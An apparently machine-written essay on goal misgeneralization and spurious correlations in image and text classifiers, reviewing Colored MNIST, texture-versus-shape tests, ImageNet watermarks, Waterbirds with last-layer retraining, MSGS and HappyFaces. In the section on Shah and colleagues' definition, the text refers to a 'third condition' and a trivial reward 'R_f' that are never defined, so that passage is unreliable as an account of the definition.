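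Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed a test called Colored MNIST so that a network that went by color would score far below chance. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in shades of gray. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Even a perfect reader of digits would therefore score only 75%. They then colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label on 80% of images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of test images. A pure color rule would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test. (Because of the flipped labels, color and digit indicate the same answer on 30% of test images, so the color rule would score 30% if the digits alone determined the correct answers.)

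Over ten runs, ordinary training produced networks that averaged 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A broken network would have scored about 50%. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public attempt to reproduce the experiment, describes some networks that collapsed, gave every image the same answer, and stayed at 50% in both training and test. The experimenters had changed only the relation between color and label, so the 17.1% is hard to explain except by reliance on color.

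The score is less informative about what else the networks were doing. A network would score 17.1% if it used the color on 89% of test images and the digit on the other 11%, or if it used the color on about 82% and guessed on the rest. In a separate run, networks that saw the digits only in gray scored 73.0% in the test. This shows that a network of this kind can learn to read the digits, but not that the networks trained on color had learned to.

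Colored MNIST gives a clear result partly because it was designed so that color, the proxy, predicts the training labels more reliably than the digits do. Training therefore favored the color rule. In this respect, the dataset is more like the ink marks around skin lesions than the coin in CoinRun. It shows that accuracy can expose a proxy rule, but it is weak evidence about which rule a network learns when both fit the training data equally well.

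### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran a well-known test with more than two labels. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. This gave them 1,280 images in 16 categories. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could recognize separately. All four were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. CNNs process an image through many small overlapping patches.

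Geirhos and colleagues scored each answer against both the shape's label and the texture's label. Among answers that matched one or the other, ResNet-50 gave the shape's label 22.1% of the time and the texture's label 77.9%. AlexNet, an older network, gave the shape's label 42.9% of the time, and people who saw the same images gave it 95.9% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would have given 50% for each, so ResNet-50's errors were not random.

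It is less clear that the texture answers were errors. ImageNet's labels don't specify whether shape or texture makes something a cat, and the experimenters told their human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. To call the answers errors, someone has to say which rule they wanted, as with the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line. ResNet-50 could at least learn the shape rule. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

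The percentages also leave out every answer that matched neither label, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. They repeated the test with a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs and allowed any ImageNet label as an answer. On average, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so three quarters matched neither. When they restricted the answers to a small set of labels, as the original scoring does, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Guessing among all the labels could hardly produce 21% texture answers, so texture did influence these networks, but "biased towards texture" describes only a minority of their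 answers in that test.

The human data has problems too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. People may have answered with the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

The way the images were made also biased the networks' answers toward texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture out of the background raised the same networks' measured preference for shape.

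In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead, and ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away. They take this as evidence against a texture bias, but the two findings are compatible, because a network can classify fairly well without texture and still rely on texture when it conflicts with shape. Similarly, the partial proxy follower in the table can score 100% once the background is gone.

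*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) uses both methods to defend the claim that CNNs have a texture bias. Small networks learned to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or texture alone was enough to get every training label right. Kayyam then tested them with the cues together, in conflict, and one at a time. The CNNs were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, accuracy collapsed and the CNNs labelled images by texture. They did better with texture alone than with shape alone. These are close to the full set of tests that the arithmetic requires. However, the images were only 28 pixels wide and the networks were never trained on photographs.

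Newer vision models rely less on texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave the original conflict images to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. When the models had to pick from a list of categories, the shape share (the percentage of answers matching the shape, among those matching either shape or texture) ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, against 22% for ResNet-50. For the models that could be tested in two different ways, an average of about 79% of answers matched either label, and the average shape share was 61.6%. Very roughly, then, 49% of their answers matched the shape, 30% the texture and 21% neither. Random guessing among the 16 labels would produce about 6%, 6% and 88%.

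Rewording the request was also enough to shift the share of shape answers between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the answers matched either label. So the models must have been able to recognize the shape in some of the images they classified by texture. This is better evidence than any single accuracy score that what a model does can differ from what it is able to do, though an ordinary image classifier takes no instructions and so can't be tested this way. The models in this study, such as GPT-4V, are now several generations old.

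More recent results depend a good deal on the test. Kim and colleagues built 6,000 new images that isolate a shape or a texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total, compared with 0.77 on the old images. They also tested six versions of two large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and all six did better with shape. But images with one cue at a time show which cues a network can use, not necessarily which it follows when they conflict. Studies that swap textures still find an effect. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 such images of objects from many viewpoints and found networks more biased toward texture than people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*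 (2026) found that standard vision models mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict images, and that training them with guidance from language moved them toward shape.

### A watermark that means "carton"

ImageNet also contains an unplanned proxy. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that ResNet-50 used this watermark to recognize cartons. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50 got 48% of those right, compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

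To measure the effect, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by putting a similar watermark on every validation image. This turned nearly all of the images into conflict items, since the watermark indicated "carton" and the object indicated one of 999 other labels. A network that relied entirely on the watermark would score 0.1%, the same as one that guessed among the 1,000 labels. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two networks, even in this extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tracked the label "carton".

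ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points. The carton rule seems to explain only part of this drop, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts top labels and the other averages probabilities, but they suggest that fewer than a third of the newly wrong answers were "carton". The rest were presumably other wrong labels, as one would expect if the writing also obscured the objects.

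The evidence that the network had learned the carton rule is still strong. The watermark raised the average probability of "carton" about a hundredfold, from 0.07%, and obscuring part of an image shouldn't favor that label in particular. Accuracy also rose by 40 points, to 88%, on the carton photographs, the few images for which the carton rule gives the correct label, whereas covering part of an object shouldn't make it easier to recognize.

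The same check gives a different result for some larger models. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lost 4.4 points of accuracy on the watermarked images, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, which is only six photographs because the validation set has 50 per class. The carton rule can therefore explain hardly any of CLIP's lost accuracy, and ranking models by their drop in accuracy would mostly measure something other than their use of that rule.

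A network may also use several proxies at once. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs relied on both the background and a watermark, each of which usually matched the label. After it was trained to stop using the background, its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. A benchmark with conflict items only for the background would have shown an improvement.

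## A broader definition, and whether classifiers meet it

A low score on conflict items can show that a classifier followed a proxy rule, but not that it could have followed the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, includes that ability in its definition. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, which covers only reinforcement learning, this one covers any learning system. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had earlier doubted that capabilities and objectives separate cleanly.

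### Capable when tuned, consistent when not

Shah and colleagues treat training as the choice of one function from a large family. For a classifier the function turns inputs into labels, and for an agent it turns observations into actions. Because of underspecification, the chosen function may not be the intended one. To say when the result is goal misgeneralization, they define two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if quick tuning would get it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of data.
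- A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Under this definition, a classifier can have a wrong goal without representing a goal internally, wanting to pursue one, or performing any search.

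The third condition is too easy to meet as written, because every classifier scores perfectly under the trivial reward R_f. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues looked for a "non-trivial task" on which the model scored near the optimum, but they don't explain what makes a task non-trivial.

The first condition goes beyond Langosco and colleagues' definition and excludes models that could not have done what the designers wanted. One of Shah and colleagues' agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the agent was given a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully around obstacles and kept losing reward. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Shah and colleagues count the first case as goal misgeneralization and the second as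 a capability failure.

Another of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. The prompt for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, contained ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When the expression was 6 + 2, however, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The intended goal was to ask no more than necessary. Gopher could evidently do the sum, because it did so one step later. A classifier gives one label and stops, so its ability to follow the intended rule is harder to see.

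### Rulers, hospitals, smiles and snow

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues write that the problem of spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". ("Spurious correlation" is the usual name for the link between a proxy and the label.) They list four cases from earlier work.

| Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tumors | Detect rulers | The classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler |
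| Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital | The classifier predicted pneumonia more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients |
| Detect criminals | Detect smiles | The "non-criminals" in the data may have been smiling and the "criminals" frowning |
| Detect wolves | Detect snow | The classifier said "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" otherwise |

The first case comes from Narla and colleagues, and the second from Zech and colleagues. The third is a study by Wu and Zhang, which Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse. The remark about smiles comes from a critique by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The fourth case is the wolf and husky classifier.

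Shah and colleagues list the model's capability as "image feature detection" in all four cases. The capabilities they list for their own examples are much more specific, such as dodging monsters and performing arithmetic. Detecting some feature of an image isn't enough to satisfy the first condition. A network that can find a ruler may be unable to recognize a tumor, and if so, its mistakes are capability failures by Shah and colleagues' own definition.

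The third condition is also in doubt for most of the classifiers in the table. A classifier that is "more likely" to label a picture "malignant" when it contains a ruler may still be far from labelling every picture by whether it contains one. Only the snow classifier's reported behavior fits its proxy rule closely. The table therefore contains four candidates for goal misgeneralization, and confirming any of them would require showing that the network could have applied the intended rule.

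### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran experiments of this kind in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, though they were not writing about goals. Each picture in their main dataset, Waterbirds, shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a background from another, and is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In the standard training set, 4,555 pictures have a matching background, such as a waterbird over water, and 240 (5%) have a mismatched one.

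They made versions of the training set in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of pictures, and another with every bird on plain gray. They trained a ResNet-50 on each, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. They then tested all four networks on pictures with backgrounds and on the same birds against gray. The scores are worst-group accuracies. (On gray, the only groups are the two kinds of bird.)

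| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network had never seen a mismatched picture, and it mislabeled most of its worst group. On gray backgrounds, it recognized the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so it must have been able to tell the birds apart even when it mislabeled them. This is good evidence that it wasn't simply incompetent.

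The second network, trained on the 95% set, is a less clear case. Its score of 73.8% alone would not show that it used a proxy. The network trained only on gray had no reason to learn a background rule, yet it scored 75.2% when backgrounds appeared, only slightly more. Unfamiliar clutter can evidently lower a network's accuracy by about 20 points. The balanced network, which scored 91.9%, is a fairer comparison because the second network had seen plenty of backgrounds.

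Even the third network followed the background rule only part of the time. It gave the background's label on 61.6% of its worst group, and on at most that share of the other mismatched group. If the four groups count equally, the background rule predicts at most about 81% of the network's labels. This is well below the near-optimal score Shah and colleagues looked for, so whether the network meets their third condition depends on how well it has to do at the other goal.

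Kirichenko and colleagues also examined why the networks assign wrong labels. Before a network computes probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. So the networks seem to have processed the bird and the background almost independently and added the results. When the two supported different labels, the one with the larger effect on the logits determined the network's answer.

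They then reversed the task, so that the network had to label the background and the bird was the proxy. With a perfect correlation in training, the worst-group score was 36.1% on whole pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The network had apparently learned both features again, but this time the bird caused its errors. When the correlation is perfect, the two tasks have essentially the same training data with different label names, so only the designers' intention determines which feature is the right goal.

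### Retraining only the last layer

Birds on gray are an easier test than birds on misleading backgrounds, and Shah and colleagues' first condition is about ability in the test setting itself. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a short retraining procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data in which the proxy usually agrees with the label.
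2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the labels. Keep everything before it fixed.
3. Collect a small balanced set of labeled pictures in which each combination of bird and background is equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the label. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw equal numbers from the others.
4. Run these pictures through the fixed part of the network and record the features of each one. For a ResNet-50 this is a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(x).
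5. Fit a new last layer to the recorded features.

With two labels, the new layer is a logistic regression:

P(waterbird | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(x) + b)).

The procedure adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, while more than 20 million other parameters stay fixed. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, so the new layer can drop features that don't help. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

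Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds data. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is whether the person is blond and the proxy is gender. It also rose on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a proxy for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. In CivilComments, the model identifies toxic comments, and the proxy is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 55.6% to 70.1%.

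The retrained networks were close to the best available on the two text datasets, although their gains there look modest. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on whichever group it handles worst, reached only 77.7% and 69.9% on the same datasets. In another run, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all mismatched pictures from the Waterbirds training data, and the network scored 31.9% on its worst group. Refitting its last layer on balanced data raised that score to 89.9%.

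*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used the same procedure to compare ordinary training with group DRO on Waterbirds. Before last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%. The two networks had followed different rules, but their features supported equally good bird classifiers. This is about the closest comparison in the published work on Waterbirds for separating what a classifier does from what it can do.

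### Features borrowed from ImageNet

One objection is that the networks had already learned a lot about birds from ImageNet, which includes many bird photographs, before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked how much this mattered by leaving out one stage of training at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after they retrained the last layer.

| Training before the last layer was refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
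|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

The objection is largely right for Waterbirds. ImageNet features alone reached 88.7%, and training on Waterbirds added about four points. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) reports a gain of only 1.81 points in a similar comparison. Without ImageNet pretraining, the refitted network did barely better than chance on its worst group. The objection is much weaker for CelebA, because a network trained only on CelebA reached 85.0%.

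The origin of an ability may not matter, since Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the model has it. If a network learns from one dataset to recognize birds and from another to rely on the background, it still has an ability that it fails to use. But the objection does undermine the stronger claim that ordinary training on biased data teaches the intended feature along with the proxy.

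Accuracy is an unreliable measure of goal misgeneralization. The Waterbirds network trained without ImageNet scored 6.9% on its worst group, where it followed the background far more consistently than the other networks did. But it also seems to have had very little ability to tell the birds apart, so it fails the first condition. The network that scored 74.9% meets that condition much better, which makes it the stronger example of goal misgeneralization despite its higher score.

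The Waterbirds pictures contain enough information for a model to learn about the birds from scratch. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues trained models to produce images for each label, then classified each picture by choosing the label that made it most probable. Such a model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird. Trained only on Waterbirds, it scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. Ordinary classifiers trained from scratch therefore have low ability partly because of how they learn, not only because there are few pictures.

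### Two pictures stacked like a domino

Kirichenko and colleagues used artificial images called Dominoes to study features without any pretraining. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognize and serves as the proxy. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to recognize. It shows a 7 or a 9 in one version of the dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The third version is called MNIST-CIFAR, after the collections that supplied the two halves. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

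When the match was perfect, networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. The experimenters then refitted the last layer on balanced images to test whether the bottom half could be decoded from the network's features. They could decode it with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but could not decode it for the cars and trucks, the hardest case. When the match was 95% or 99%, they could decode the bottom half in every version, with almost the same accuracy as a network trained on bottom halves alone.

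Blacking out the top half would have been a simpler but misleading test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the top digit may treat an empty top half as a 1. The missing watermark that meant "horse" poses the same problem.

A control experiment makes the results at 100% correlation less impressive. The experimenters trained networks only on the top digits, then refitted the last layer on full images. Nothing in the original training rewarded learning about the bottom halves, yet these networks scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Features that help tell 0 from 1 apparently also help tell a coat from a dress. At 100% correlation, the networks trained on full images beat this control only on the digits, where they scored about 99%. Their decoded score on the clothes was high, but no higher than the control's.

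Therefore, only the version with digits at the bottom shows both complete reliance on the proxy and a clear sign that the network had learned something about the intended feature from training. At 95% and 99%, decoding did better than the control in all three versions, so a small number of conflict items in training seems to make a large difference to what a network learns.

### When training builds the intended feature

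A network that already gets the right answer from a proxy can still lower its penalty by learning a second predictive feature, because the penalty −log p keeps falling as p, the probability it assigns to the correct label, approaches 1. Learning the intended feature can also reduce the large penalty on the few conflict items, where the proxy gives the wrong answer. How much of the intended feature a network learns depends on the data and the training.

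In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this using strings of +1s and −1s. For example, the intended feature could be the product of ten particular entries and the proxy the product of four others. Products of more entries are harder to learn, so they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly. The networks learned the intended feature more slowly when the proxy was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. With unlimited new examples, they eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples, but they also kept the proxy.

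The networks had formed two groups of neurons, one for each feature. Qiu and colleagues report that last-layer retraining works mainly by reducing the weights on the proxy group. This fits the finding that the logits for bird and background add together.

More recent work suggests that the length of training and the choice of training method matter too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network learns the proxy faster at the start if the proxy's signal is strong enough to make up for the examples on which it misleads. Stopping training early may therefore leave a network with less of the intended feature than it would have had later. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two standard procedures for adjusting a network's parameters, SGD and Adam, on data like Qiu and colleagues'. Networks trained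 with Adam learned more of the intended feature, as measured by refitting the last layer.

Errors in the labels can reverse the whole result. Ye and colleagues analyzed a simple linear network that predicts a number from an intended feature and a proxy. Let η_i² be the variance of the noise in the relation between the intended feature and the label, and η_p² the variance of the noise in the proxy. The lowest training error comes from giving the intended feature a share

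α = η_p² / (η_i² + η_p²)

of the weight and the proxy the rest. If the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, α is 1. If its noise has three times the variance of the proxy's, α is 1/4. Once the proxy stops predicting the label, the new last layer has to scale up that quarter, and it amplifies the useless proxy signal along with it.

Ye and colleagues tested the idea by flipping labels in Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training pictures. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds improved on the ImageNet features by the 1.81 points mentioned above. With 10% of the labels wrong, training lowered the worst-group score after retraining by 5.5 points compared with the unchanged ImageNet features. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half of the image had the noisier relation to the label.

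This matters for the medical cases in Shah and colleagues' table. If a ruler in the image, or the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, predicted the recorded diagnosis more reliably than the visible lesion did, the network may have learned little about lesions.

Izmailov and colleagues provide some evidence from real medical images. In a collection of chest X-rays, most pictures of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so the drain is a proxy for the diagnosis. ImageNet contains little that resembles an X-ray, so a network has to learn most of what it needs from the X-rays themselves. After last-layer retraining, ordinary training did about as well as giving more weight to the rarer label, the one alternative they could apply to this dataset. They found the same for satellite photographs, where they compared more methods. These comparisons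 show that ordinary training was no worse than the other methods at building useful features, but not that the features were good enough to recognize a collapsed lung reliably without the drain.

### What quick tuning proves

Retraining could also teach a network the intended feature instead of revealing that it was already there. Shah and colleagues took their idea of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. In that paper, tuning is evidence of a capability only if it draws on what is latent in the model "rather than adding new capabilities". This is the right distinction, but applying it requires already knowing what was latent. Shah and colleagues instead compare tuning with learning from scratch, which researchers can measure. They don't say how large the difference has to be, and in a toy example about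 booking flights they call the matter "a thorny question".

The problem hardly arose for Codex, because the experimenters changed only its prompt. Codex wrote worse code when the example solutions in the prompt had subtle bugs than when they were correct, so it was able to write better code than it did with the buggy examples. The experimenters thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused Codex, because its training data included plenty of bad code. The test of Waterbirds networks on gray backgrounds also changes only the input, not the model.

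The advantage of last-layer retraining over learning from scratch differs between the two image datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer of the network from scratch on the balanced data. On Waterbirds this gave a worst-group score of 35.6%, against 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer, so a network could not have learned to recognize the birds from the balanced pictures alone. On CelebA the two scores were 77.8% and 88.3%, so a network could learn most of what it needed from the balanced pictures alone.

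Neither dataset answers both objections well. On Waterbirds, retraining clearly drew on an existing ability, but most of that ability came from ImageNet. On CelebA, the network could do well without ImageNet, but a good part of its ability may have come from the retraining data. Dominoes comes closer to answering both objections, at least when the correlation is below 100%, because its networks started from random parameters and did better than the control.

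Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old, which suggested that refitting the layer was useful in itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that better group balance explained most of the gains, and that retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the balance was really the same. Retraining works because the balanced data includes more conflict items, and the labels on those items indicate which rule the designers want. Work on agents depends on the same kind of information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes a reliable reward in levels where the true goal and the proxy differ, and compares this to the assumptions in research on spurious correlations.

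A high score after retraining also doesn't show which features the new layer uses. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines linear classifiers that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to check whether it represents a concept. These classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying on features that are only correlated with the concept. A balanced set of Waterbirds pictures removes the correlation between bird type and background, but waterbirds may also differ from landbirds in size, color, or how much of the picture they fill. A retrained layer might use any of these differences. This may not matter for Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires only good performance on the task in the test setting. It would matter if someone concluded that the network had the concept of a waterbird and would apply it in other settings.

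A feature that can be decoded from a network may not be one that the network could use. This is a serious worry for features in the middle of a network, since later layers may discard them. It is less serious at the last layer, because the original layer and the refitted one differ only in their weights. On Waterbirds, the original layer already used the bird, as the 94% score on gray shows, but the background outweighed it. There is no such evidence for the Dominoes networks that scored 0%, since the bottom half could be decoded but only a different last layer visibly used it.

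Refitting the last layer can also underestimate what a network has learned. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR. They then replaced each half of an image in turn with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. The intended half accounted for 69.9% of the combined change after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. It accounted for 95.6% in a network trained with no correlation between the halves.

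Chew and Wang trace the shortfall to a step just before the last layer, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. Before that step, the same feature often responds to the digit in one place and the vehicle in another. Averaging mixes the two, and no choice of last-layer weights can fully separate them. This is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the two features occupy separate neurons, although the difference may depend on the architecture. Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with a small module that learns which positions to attend to. When they trained only that module and the last layer on balanced data, the intended half's share rose to 95.2%.

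The same limit may apply to texture and shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. Its share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, well short of the 81% that training the whole network on those pictures had produced. Full retraining may have added shape information that the original network lacked, or the original network may already have contained information that a new last layer couldn't extract. We can't tell which from the scores, and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which layers one may retrain for the tuning to count as quick.

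## Classification benchmarks built to show which rule was learned

Kirichenko and colleagues had to make several new versions of Waterbirds to find out what their networks were able to do, in addition to how they behaved. Other researchers have built benchmarks specifically to show which rule a model learned. In the simplest design, two known rules both fit every training label but give opposite answers on the test examples. The better benchmarks also check separately whether the model could have learned the rule it didn't follow.

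### Grammar or the word "the"

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS, for language models. Developers pretrain a language model on a large amount of ordinary text, and can then fine-tune it into a classifier by training it a little further on labeled examples. MSGS was built to test which features of a sentence the model uses when more than one fits the labels.

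The benchmark pairs each of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". This gives 20 tasks with two labels each. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 has an "-ing" main verb and contains "the", and every sentence labeled 0 has neither. The sentences labeled 0 do contain an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause, so looking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence doesn't separate the labels. A program writes the sentences from templates, which keeps them grammatical but makes some odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes").

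In the test, the two features always indicate opposite labels, so every sentence is a conflict item. The grammatical feature determines the correct answer. The test sentences also come from new templates, and where a task depends on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses words that were not in training.

Warstadt and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between answers and correct labels that runs from −1 to 1. If the two labels are equally common and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is simply

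2a − 1,

where a is the accuracy. A model that always follows the grammar scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. A score of 0 could come from guessing or from following each rule half the time. MSGS also includes sentences from the new templates in which the two features still coincide, and these can separate the two cases.

Nine control tasks test what each pretrained model can learn. Each task involves only one of the nine features, so its labels are unambiguous. If a model scored below 0.7 (85% accuracy in the balanced case) on a feature's control task, Warstadt and colleagues dropped its results for every task that used that feature. Most models scored almost perfectly on most controls, but models pretrained on little text could not learn two of the grammatical features well. One of these features is the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep", where "eager"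 describes Sue, and "Sue is likely to sleep", where "likely" does not describe her.

The experimenters pretrained twelve versions of a language model called RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. The twelve versions mostly followed the surface features, even though they had passed the controls for grammar. Only the public version followed the grammar with any regularity, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The choice also depended on which surface feature was available. Most models ignored sentence length but readily used title-style capitalization.

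Next, the experimenters replaced a few of the 10,000 or so training sentences with conflict items labeled by the grammar.

| Words in pretraining | Share of conflict items at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

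For the models pretrained on a billion words, about 30 sentences in 10,000 were enough. Thirty sentences are unlikely to have taught a model what a main verb is, so those models probably had most of the ability already and had been using something else. This comes close to what Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. A model that passes the grammar control and scores near −1 almost always follows the surface rule, whereas the Waterbirds networks followed the background only part of the time.

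The match with goal misgeneralization isn't perfect. The control task fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on thousands of sentences, so it shows that the copy could learn the feature, but not that the classifier that relied on the word "the" still had it. As with last-layer retraining, the extra training may have taught some of the ability. The public version of RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, in addition to the encyclopedia articles and books used for the other models, so the amount of text may not be the only reason it did better.

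The training labels fit both rules equally well, so a model could not tell from them which rule was intended. Warstadt and colleagues decided that the grammatical rule was right because it is more useful in most work with language.

### A smiling face marked "SAD"

In 2022, the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, an image benchmark that it described as a test of goal misgeneralization with a classifier in place of an agent. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled training pictures the word always matches the expression. A classifier could therefore fit the labels equally well by learning to recognize smiles or to read the word.

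Aligned AI did not declare either rule correct. Labeling a smiling face marked "SAD" as sad is a mistake if the developers wanted the classifier to recognize emotions, but correct if they wanted it to extract text. In Aligned AI's view, the algorithm should find both rules and then ask a person which one they meant.

To make this possible, the algorithm also receives unlabeled pictures that include conflict items. Aligned AI calls the share of conflict items in this unlabeled set the mix rate. The algorithm has to use the labeled and unlabeled pictures to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The score is their average accuracy on a set in which all four combinations of face and word are equally common. A lower mix rate makes the task harder, so the benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. It also records the average score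 for mix rates from 0% to 30%.

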